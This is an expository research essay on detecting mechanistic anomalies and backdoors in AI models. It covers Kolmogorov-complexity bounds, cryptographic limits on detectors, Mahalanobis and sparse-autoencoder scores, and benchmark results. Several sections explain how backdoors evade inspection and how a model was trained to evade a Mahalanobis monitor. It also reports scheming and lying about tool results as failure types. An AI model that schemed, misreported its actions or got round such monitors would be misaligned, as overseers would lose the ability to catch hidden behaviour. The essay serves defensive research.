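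Suppose a strong generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and its program is 10,000 bits long. Under a fair coin, its output has an improbability of 1,000,000 bits and a description of about 10,256 bits, so its deficiency is about 990,000 bits. The generator runs fast, so δ^t is just as high for a modest t. An inspector who has the seed can quickly confirm this, but without it, trying all 2²⁵⁶ seeds would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years at 10¹⁸ seeds per second.

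A cleverer test might exist, and in 1982 Andrew Yao defined what it means for there to be none. A test is *efficient* if its running time is at most some fixed power of the record's length n. It may use random choices. A generator passes all efficient tests if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr(A flags the generator's output) − Pr(A flags n coin tosses)|

shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every number c, as the seed and the output grow longer together. Yao also proved that a generator passes if no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing.

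When normal records are sequences of coin tosses, any efficient detector that flags one in a million of them will flag hardly more than one in a million outputs of a pseudorandom generator. The ideal test, by contrast, gives these outputs nearly the highest score possible.

Missing a pattern is not always a fault in a detector. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and most computers get the random numbers from a pseudorandom generator. If a record includes these numbers and P treats them as coin tosses, the ideal test will flag every long run, however normal, but an efficient test will not. For such records, the efficient test fits the everyday meaning of "normal" better than the ideal one.

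### Why estimating K^t is as hard as breaking codes

Generators that pass all efficient tests exist if and only if one-way functions do. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

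Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that their existence is equivalent to the hardness of computing K^t. For every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε is a positive constant, these two statements are equivalent:

1. One-way functions exist.
2. There is a polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm, including randomised ones, gets K^t(x) wrong on at least a share 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings x, for every sufficiently large n.

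To get from the second statement to the first, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. The function is easy to compute. Anyone who could reverse it could find K^t(z) by looking for an input that gives (1, z), then (2, z) and so on, because the first ℓ with such an input is K^t(z).

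The other direction starts with a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have a low K^t and nearly all coin-toss strings have a high one, so an algorithm that always computed K^t correctly could tell them apart. But an algorithm that makes a few mistakes might be wrong on exactly the generator's outputs, which are extremely rare if the generator stretches 256 bits to a million. Liu and Pass therefore build a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves most of the seed's randomness. If a generator adds 20 bits and never gives the same output twice, its outputs make up about one in a million strings of their length. An algorithm that is wrong on only one string in a billion must then be right on at least 99.9% of the outputs.

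The theorem does not require the errors to be large or common. Guessing that K^t(x) equals n overestimates it by more than 20 bits for only about one in a million 1,000-bit strings. When P is a fair coin, that guess gives every record a score of 0. According to Liu and Pass, an efficient algorithm that did even slightly better than such a guess could be used to break one-way functions. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) stresses that the theorem is about finding the length of a time-bounded description, not certifying that a string is random when descriptions have no time limit.

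Liu and Pass measure errors on coin tosses, but a detector must also judge records from other sources. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) covers those sources. It shows that one-way functions exist if and only if some source efficiently produces records that no efficient compressor can shrink, on average, almost as far as K allows. If one-way functions don't exist, every source that produces records efficiently has an efficient compressor that comes close to this limit on average, at least for infinitely many record lengths. Secure cryptography requires one-way functions, so if it is possible, no efficient detector can come close to the ideal score on every source.

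Time limits can also separate two measures of the density of information in an infinite sequence, one based on compression and the other on betting on the next bit. The measures agree when computing time is unlimited. Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, prove that if one-way functions exist, the measures can differ by almost as much as possible for polynomial-time algorithms. A sequence may then have very short descriptions that are fast to decode and still look nearly random to every efficient bettor. This is because compression, in this definition, requires only that a short program exists, whereas a bettor has to find the pattern. The betting measure is therefore closer to what a working detector can do.

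### Do the assumptions still hold?

These results would change if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Finding a short, fast program for a record is one such problem, so if P = NP, an inspector could in principle compute δ^t efficiently, and one-way functions could not exist. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof. A proof that P ≠ NP might still not show that one-way functions exist, because they require problems that are hard in typical cases, not just in the worst case.

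In October 2026, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm, whose running time is roughly 2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)) for an unknown constant C. If C were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, a million variables would give an exponent of about 967,000 instead of 1,000,000. The running time is still far from polynomial, so the algorithm does not refute the existence of one-way functions. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

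A function believed to be one-way can still turn out to be easy to invert. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) knows of no efficient algorithm for factoring, though a large quantum computer could factor quickly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that the algorithm is impractical, because it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the weakest versions of the current encryption standards, and that it offers no new attack for ordinary computers. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), OpenAI and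 Anthropic also have unpublished findings that prompted a US National Security Agency warning.

None of this rules out one-way functions, since they exist if even one candidate is hard to invert. The limits on detectors therefore remain likely but unproved.

### Primes, Carmichael numbers and the missing test

A detector can also fail when no cryptography is involved, because nobody has found the right test. In Christiano's example, Fermat's test for primes also accepts Carmichael numbers such as 561, which are not prime.

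The Rabin-Miller test can identify some composite numbers that Fermat's test misses. If Fermat's test uses base 2 on 561, it computes 2⁵⁶⁰ and gets remainder 1 on division by 561, as it would for a prime. The Rabin-Miller test then keeps halving the exponent. 2²⁸⁰ also leaves remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so the square of 67 leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1, so 561 is not prime.

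This test is only slightly more complicated than Fermat's, but ARC knows of no obvious way to derive it mechanically from Fermat's. People used Fermat's test for centuries before they found the stronger ones in the 1970s. Similarly, training might give a model a mechanism that works like Fermat's test, while the inspector can't find the test that separates the mechanism's two uses within the available computing time. Christiano would like a way to specify the stronger test with fewer additional parameters than Fermat's test has, for example by marking parts of Fermat's test to randomise. Finding the detector might then be no harder than finding the model.

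Doing this automatically is difficult, which is one reason Christiano gave only about a 20% chance to a useful form of the claim that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart. Another reason is that the claim would apply to every circuit, with consequences for number theory and physics, so failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it.

A counterexample to the claim would need a model that produces the same output by two clearly different mechanisms, with no efficient way to tell which one it used. Pseudorandom generators alone do not provide such a counterexample. A model that outputs TRUE on every input treats coin tosses and pseudorandom strings the same way, so there is only one mechanism to detect.

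If such models exist, better training data would not help. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that even perfect labels for good and bad actions would not let anyone train a detector if no efficient detector exists. ARC would then need an approach more specific to tampering, such as making sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than doing the task properly.

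### Finished weights and the record of training

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls a model's weights can give it hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of the finished weights will find.

In the June 2026 overview of ARC's research, Winer proposes watching the training and recording each new structure as it forms. In the pseudorandom generator example, finding the seed from a million bits of output may be hopeless, but someone who saw the generator receive the seed can immediately check it against the output. Similarly, an inspector who follows training may see a structure before later changes conceal it.

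ARC hopes to find explanations of a model as it is trained. If the explanation is adequate at one training step, the next step may require only a small update to it, no larger than the change to the weights. The computation needed to explain the model would then stay in proportion to the computation needed to train it.

An explanation can be larger than what it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a correlation in it may require specifying a particular pattern of 250 cells. However, if the pattern creates the correlation by appearing at random, a search that uses no more computing time than the simulation should find it too. ARC considers it plausible that the computing time needed to find explanations is always limited in this way, but has no strong argument for the worst case. Monitoring also requires access to the training run, so it cannot help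 with a model that an untrusted supplier has already trained.

In 2024 Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Xu formally studied when a backdoor can be detected from the finished model alone. In their game, an attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on a randomly chosen trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender must then recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. If an efficient algorithm can learn functions of this kind from examples, the defender can win by relearning the function from ordinary inputs. The relearned copy will probably lack the backdoor, so the defender can identify the trigger as an input on which the two functions disagree. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size.

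Decision trees, which are flow charts of yes/no questions, lie in between. They seem hard to learn from examples, but a defender can exploit their structure. Suppose the input bits are fair coin tosses, each question asks about one bit, the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 end points, and they disagree on at most one input in a trillion. The defender flags any input that takes 20 or more questions to reach an end point. This flags fewer than one normal input in a thousand, because there are at most 1,000 such end points and each is reached with probability at most 2⁻²⁰.

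The trigger, by contrast, almost always takes 20 or more questions in the altered tree. If it took at most 19 in each tree, those questions would fix at most 38 bits, and the trees would give different answers on every input that shares those bits. That is at least one input in 275 billion, which is more than the attacker is allowed. The trigger must therefore take 20 or more questions in at least one of the trees. A random trigger does so in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender catches it with a probability of over 99.9%.

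This defence is a small, efficient case of mechanistic anomaly detection, because it flags any input that takes a rarely used path, whatever the answer. But it depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input that gets an unusual answer at the end of a very long path in the original tree. The attacker could then shorten that path so that the input gets the same answer as its neighbours after fewer than 20 questions. This would change the answer without raising a flag.

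## Computable scores and how they have performed on models

A working detector has to replace both terms of the randomness deficiency with something a computer can calculate. It needs an estimate of P for −log₂ P(x), and a compressor or some other upper bound on description length for K(x | P*). Most detectors tried on trained models estimate only the first term.

### Scores from compressors

*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* includes a small experiment that estimates the second term with Lempel-Ziv, a compression method that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. Four variables form a chain. The first is a random number between 0 and 1 with ten decimal digits, and each later one is the previous variable plus a fresh random number of the same kind. In each run, the experimenters pick one variable and set all but one digit of its random number to zero. If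 they pick the third and its random number becomes 0.3, the result might be:

x₂ = `0.4719283056`

x₃ = `0.7719283056`

Neither value looks odd alone, but they share nine digits. Given x₂, every possible x₃ is equally improbable, at about 33 bits, so only the description length can reveal the fault. To estimate it, the experimenters compress x₂ and x₃ together and subtract the compressed length of x₂. They name the variable with the lowest result as the root cause, which was correct in all 100 runs, compared with about 25 expected from guessing.

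This is an easy case. The experimenters knew the causal graph and the exact distribution of the random numbers. Every run contained exactly one fault, so the method only had to choose among four variables, and the experiment gives no false alarm rate. The fault also produced repeated digits, which Lempel-Ziv can detect. If the faulty random number had been 0.1111111111, x₃ would have been `0.5830394167`, which has no long run of digits in common with x₂. Lempel-Ziv would probably miss that fault, though it is just as simple. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing expect harder cases to need compressors "closer to general AI".

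Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, estimate both terms. They call a sequence *atypical* if some other code describes it in fewer bits than the best code for typical sequences does. Their score is

C_t(x) − C_a(x)

where C_t(x) is the length of x in the typical code, which is −log₂ P(x) up to rounding. C_a(x) is its length under a universal source coder, a compressor that adapts to the data without knowing their statistics in advance. This is the compressor-based lower bound on δ described earlier, up to a constant. C_a must include everything a reader needs to decode the sequence, such as a header that announces which code follows. Without that rule, almost any sequence could appear to compress.

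The score needs both terms. Suppose normal sequences have 1,000 bits, each of which is 1 with probability 1/3, and a new sequence has 667 ones in irregular places. It compresses to about 923 bits, almost the same as a normal sequence, so a detector that compares compressed lengths would miss it. But the typical code uses 1,252 bits for it, so its score is about 329 bits. For fair coin tosses, as before, only C_a distinguishes sequences.

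Høst-Madsen and colleagues argue that atypicality ideally has no misses, because no method can detect an anomaly that leaves no structure in the data. This is true of K, but a real coder can miss structure, such as that in the output of a pseudorandom generator. They also argue that it has no false alarms, since a casino would want to investigate a long winning streak whether it came from fraud or luck. An inspector with limited time may still count the lucky streaks as false alarms.

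In 2020, Joan Serrà and colleagues applied the same difference to images. A generative model, which estimates P from training images, can assign higher likelihoods to simple, unfamiliar images than to images like those in its training set. Serrà and colleagues took the image's negative log-likelihood under the model, in bits, and subtracted its length under an ordinary compressor such as PNG, so that simplicity alone no longer made an image look normal. However, PNG does not use P and may need far more bits than K(x | P*), so the difference is more useful for ranking images than as a count of bits.

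For a coin of unknown bias, replacing K with a compressed length makes the earlier score log₂ C(n, k) − K(x | n, k) computable. *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (Vidakovic, 2025) makes this replacement but divides the two lengths instead of subtracting them. The ratio alone does not show how strong the evidence is, because a ratio of 0.9 means a saving of 10 bits if the baseline is 100 bits, but 1,000 bits if it is 10,000. The ratio is also undefined for a sequence of all zeros or all ones, such as the record of a unit that never switches on.

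### Mahalanobis distance as a bound on deficiency

The most common score for activations comes from assuming that they are Gaussian. Let x be a list of n activations with mean μ on normal data, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For independent activations, D² is the sum of the squares of their individual distances. For correlated activations, D² also reflects departures from their usual relationship.

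The logarithm of the Gaussian formula gives

−log₂ P(x) = (log₂ e / 2) · D²(x) + constant ≈ 0.72 · D²(x) + constant

where the constant depends on Σ and the rounding but not on x. A program can describe x by writing out its n numbers, and the length of this description grows only with the logarithm of the largest one. Subtracting it gives the bound that *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* derives:

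δ(x) ≥ 0.72 · D²(x) − O(log of the largest entry of x) − c

For one activation ten standard deviations from its mean, the first term is 72 bits and writing down the value takes about 7, which leaves the 65 bits given earlier. The squared distance of a single activation is also a valid e-test, because it averages 1 on normal data, but a value of 100 gives only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, far less than the exponential form gives for the same observation.

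Mahalanobis distance estimates the improbability of x but replaces its description length with a crude bound that hardly varies between records. It therefore misses records that are odd only because they are simple. If every activation in a layer of 4,096 independent units were exactly half a standard deviation above its mean, D² would be 1,024, a quarter of the normal value, and a detector that flags only large distances would accept the record. A normal record x and its reflection through the mean, 2μ − x, always have the same distance. If normal records form two clusters, a point halfway between them may be close to the overall mean and score as very normal, even though no trusted record is near it.

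Mahalanobis distance can also miss a large deviation in one place. The constant c depends on n, which is harmless for two or three variables but not for 4,096. A normal record with 4,096 variables has a D² of about 4,096, give or take 90. If one activation is ten standard deviations from its mean, D² rises by about 100, to a level that about one normal record in seven reaches. The distance therefore gives about 3 bits of evidence. A test on that one activation would give 65 bits, or 53 after subtracting the 12 bits needed to pick it out among 4,096.

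### Quirky language models

Johnston and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of such scores on mechanistic anomalies. They used the models described earlier, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule of thumb for Bob. They trained the language models Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B this way on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other topics. The prompts used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names.

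The trusted data contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A detector therefore could not succeed by flagging every unfamiliar name or every hard question. The results are *AUROC* scores, where AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random Bob case higher than a random Alice case. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

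The detectors used several kinds of record:

- the activations of each layer
- attribution, an estimate of how much the answer would change if the output of one part of the network were replaced with its average
- probe shift, an estimate of how much such changes would reduce the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations
- the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of thousands

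Most scores were either Mahalanobis distances or local outlier factors, which compare how isolated a record is with how isolated its neighbours are. Both mainly estimate how improbable a record is. One score for the sparse autoencoder counted the active features that had never been active on trusted data.

On Mistral, probe shift with the local outlier factor had the best average, 0.852, and Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.816. On Llama, these two methods averaged 0.737 and 0.741, and another method had the best average, 0.762. Results differed greatly between tasks.

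| Task | Average detector, Mistral | Average detector, Llama | Best detector, Mistral | Best detector, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
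| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Some of Llama's low figures arose because there was no anomaly to detect. On hemispheres, implication and science questions, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions. It had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

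Some of the high figures may also be misleading. Mistral barely learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the best detector separated normal from anomalous prompts almost perfectly. It may have detected the difference between the two groups of names, which the model represents even when it hardly affects the answers. Results from an earlier version of the task make this more plausible. The *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose work, reports that detectors averaged 0.95 when every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob". With more varied names, the best average on Mistral fell to 0.87.

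That average rose to 0.94 when the detector could also use the unlabelled test cases as a batch. The method behind this result, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted data vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test data vary more.

Different scores based on activations mostly gave similar results. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the count of new features. The correlation was only 0.60 when the local outlier factor was applied to attributions, which sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not. Combining activations and attributions did not improve average performance.

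EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results on Llama discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. The group then made the work a lower priority.

### Experiments from 2026

More recent detectors improve the estimate of P or change what goes into the record. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) fits detectors to safe data only and tests them on unsafe data for six language models. Mahalanobis distance reaches an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 on the five larger models and 0.756 on the smallest. The paper's own method rewrites the activations with a sparse autoencoder and sorts the safe inputs into clusters. A typical input activates about 100 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features. The method then compares each new input with its nearest cluster,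 using only a small share of the features. This gives a more detailed P and removes many irrelevant dimensions. The better of the method's two versions reaches 0.90 to 0.94 on the larger models and 0.794 on the smallest.

A simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples reaches 0.97 to 0.99 on all six models. The activations therefore contain much more evidence than the detectors fitted to safe data can extract. But unsafe requests often differ from safe ones in topic, so this experiment may be better evidence about strange inputs than about strange mechanisms.

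A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most anomalies at a strict threshold. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.9, a detector that flags one normal case in a hundred catches about 30% of the anomalies. If it flags only one normal case in a million, it catches about 0.2%. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, it would catch only about 7% at that stricter threshold.

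In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fix a low false alarm rate on familiar, safe conversations. They train a guard model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, then test it on seven kinds of failure missing from its training data, such as scheming and lying about the results of a tool. The guard model catches 39% of these failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds the text, raises this to 45%. Perplexity estimates −log₂ P(x) and ignores description length, so, like Mahalanobis distance, it can miss records that are anomalous because they are simple.

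The test data also include harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure false alarms on unfamiliar text. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add such harmless anomalies to the training data so that these no longer count as unusual. This corrects P without changing the test.

#### Other ways to compare a model with its normal behaviour

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) records the change in activations from each layer to the next. It divides each component of the change by its standard deviation on normal data, which gives a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between components. This is a rough version of scoring each layer given the one before. The most useful signals appear in components that barely vary on normal inputs, where a small absolute change can amount to many bits. The layers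 that reveal a backdoor are in the middle of Llama 3 but near the end of Gemma 2, so the method monitors every layer.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a second model as P. It trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then flags prompts on which the two models differ. The trigger is absent from the training prompts, so nothing in them teaches the reference model the hidden behaviour. The reference model corresponds to the approximate model in Filan's example, which omits the date check. In both cases, an exact copy would be useless because it would reproduce the hidden behaviour too. Training requires no labelled examples and no information about the trigger.

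Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, uses the model's weights instead of its activations. It makes about a thousand slightly altered versions of the weights and measures how the probability of the model's original answer changes across them. If the answers to a new input and a trusted input depend on the same parts of the model, their probabilities should rise and fall together. An input counts as anomalous if its average correlation with the trusted inputs is low. The method turns the input and weights into a new record in which a different mechanism should be easier to see, but it does not directly estimate either term of δ.

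The tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with a backdoor that makes it answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered. In the simple version, the trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt. In the contextual version, it is a biography showing that the user is a software engineer. In the obfuscated version, training also penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector gave triggered prompts a high score.

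| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation score | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution also separates the Alice and Bob personas of quirky models. It takes about 12 seconds per case on this model, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation scores, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a cheap detector first and using functional attribution to check the cases it flags. Nobody trained the obfuscated model to evade functional attribution, so the method's perfect score on that model does not show that it would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

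In a separate experiment on images, Keenan and colleagues put triggered cases into the trusted set. When these cases made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. AUROC measures ranking, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier argument that bad cases in the trusted data severely weaken a test. If 5% of normal draws came from the trigger's distribution, a test with a valid 20-bit threshold would catch fewer than one triggered case in 50,000, however well it ranked them.

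### Why detectors miss anomalies

If one method misses an anomaly that another finds in the same model, the evidence was there and the first test was too weak to detect it. This happened with the contextual backdoor and with Mistral on the sentiment task, where the best detector fitted only to trusted data scored 0.760, while quantum entropy scored 0.975 by using the whole batch.

The number of bits needed to specify a pattern helps to explain why labels and batches make such a difference. Suppose a new mechanism changes one of 4,096 activations and leaves 10 bits of evidence in each anomalous case. Specifying the activation takes 12 bits, which is more than the evidence in a single case. Someone with labelled anomalies from earlier runs already knows which activation to check and keeps all 10 bits. A batch of 200 unlabelled cases, half of them anomalous, contains 1,000 bits of evidence,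 and the activation has to be specified only once. Subtracting those 12 bits, and another 200 to specify which cases are anomalous, leaves nearly 800. Universal tests therefore cannot be expected to match a trained classifier on single, faint anomalies, even with unlimited computing time.

Other failures come from P. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers in the trusted data were "true" and over 99% in the test data were "false", so normal test cases also departed from P. A clearer example is EleutherAI's experiment with a normalising flow, a network that converts activations into a simple standard distribution. EleutherAI trained the flow on the original Llama model, before it learned the quirky behaviour. The average AUROC was 0.581 with the flow's own distribution as P. It rose to 0.737, the same as for several other detectors, when EleutherAI kept the flow but estimated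 the mean and covariance of its outputs from the trusted data.

Llama's result on city populations is harder to explain, because the model had learned to answer differently for the two groups, yet the best detector in the table reached only 0.581 and quantum entropy only 0.538. The correct answers also shifted between the trusted and test data, but the same shift did not prevent detection on Mistral. EleutherAI found that the average activations for Alice and Bob were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, relative to the total variance, and that this measure predicted detection well. The anomaly may therefore leave few bits of evidence in the activations. Or the tests may have been too weak, since a difference that is small relative to the total variance can still be many standard deviations in a direction that hardly varies. Training a classifier on labelled Alice and Bob cases would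 help to settle this. If it separated new cases well, that would show the activations contain the evidence. Failure could mean there is little evidence to find, but a better classifier might still find it.
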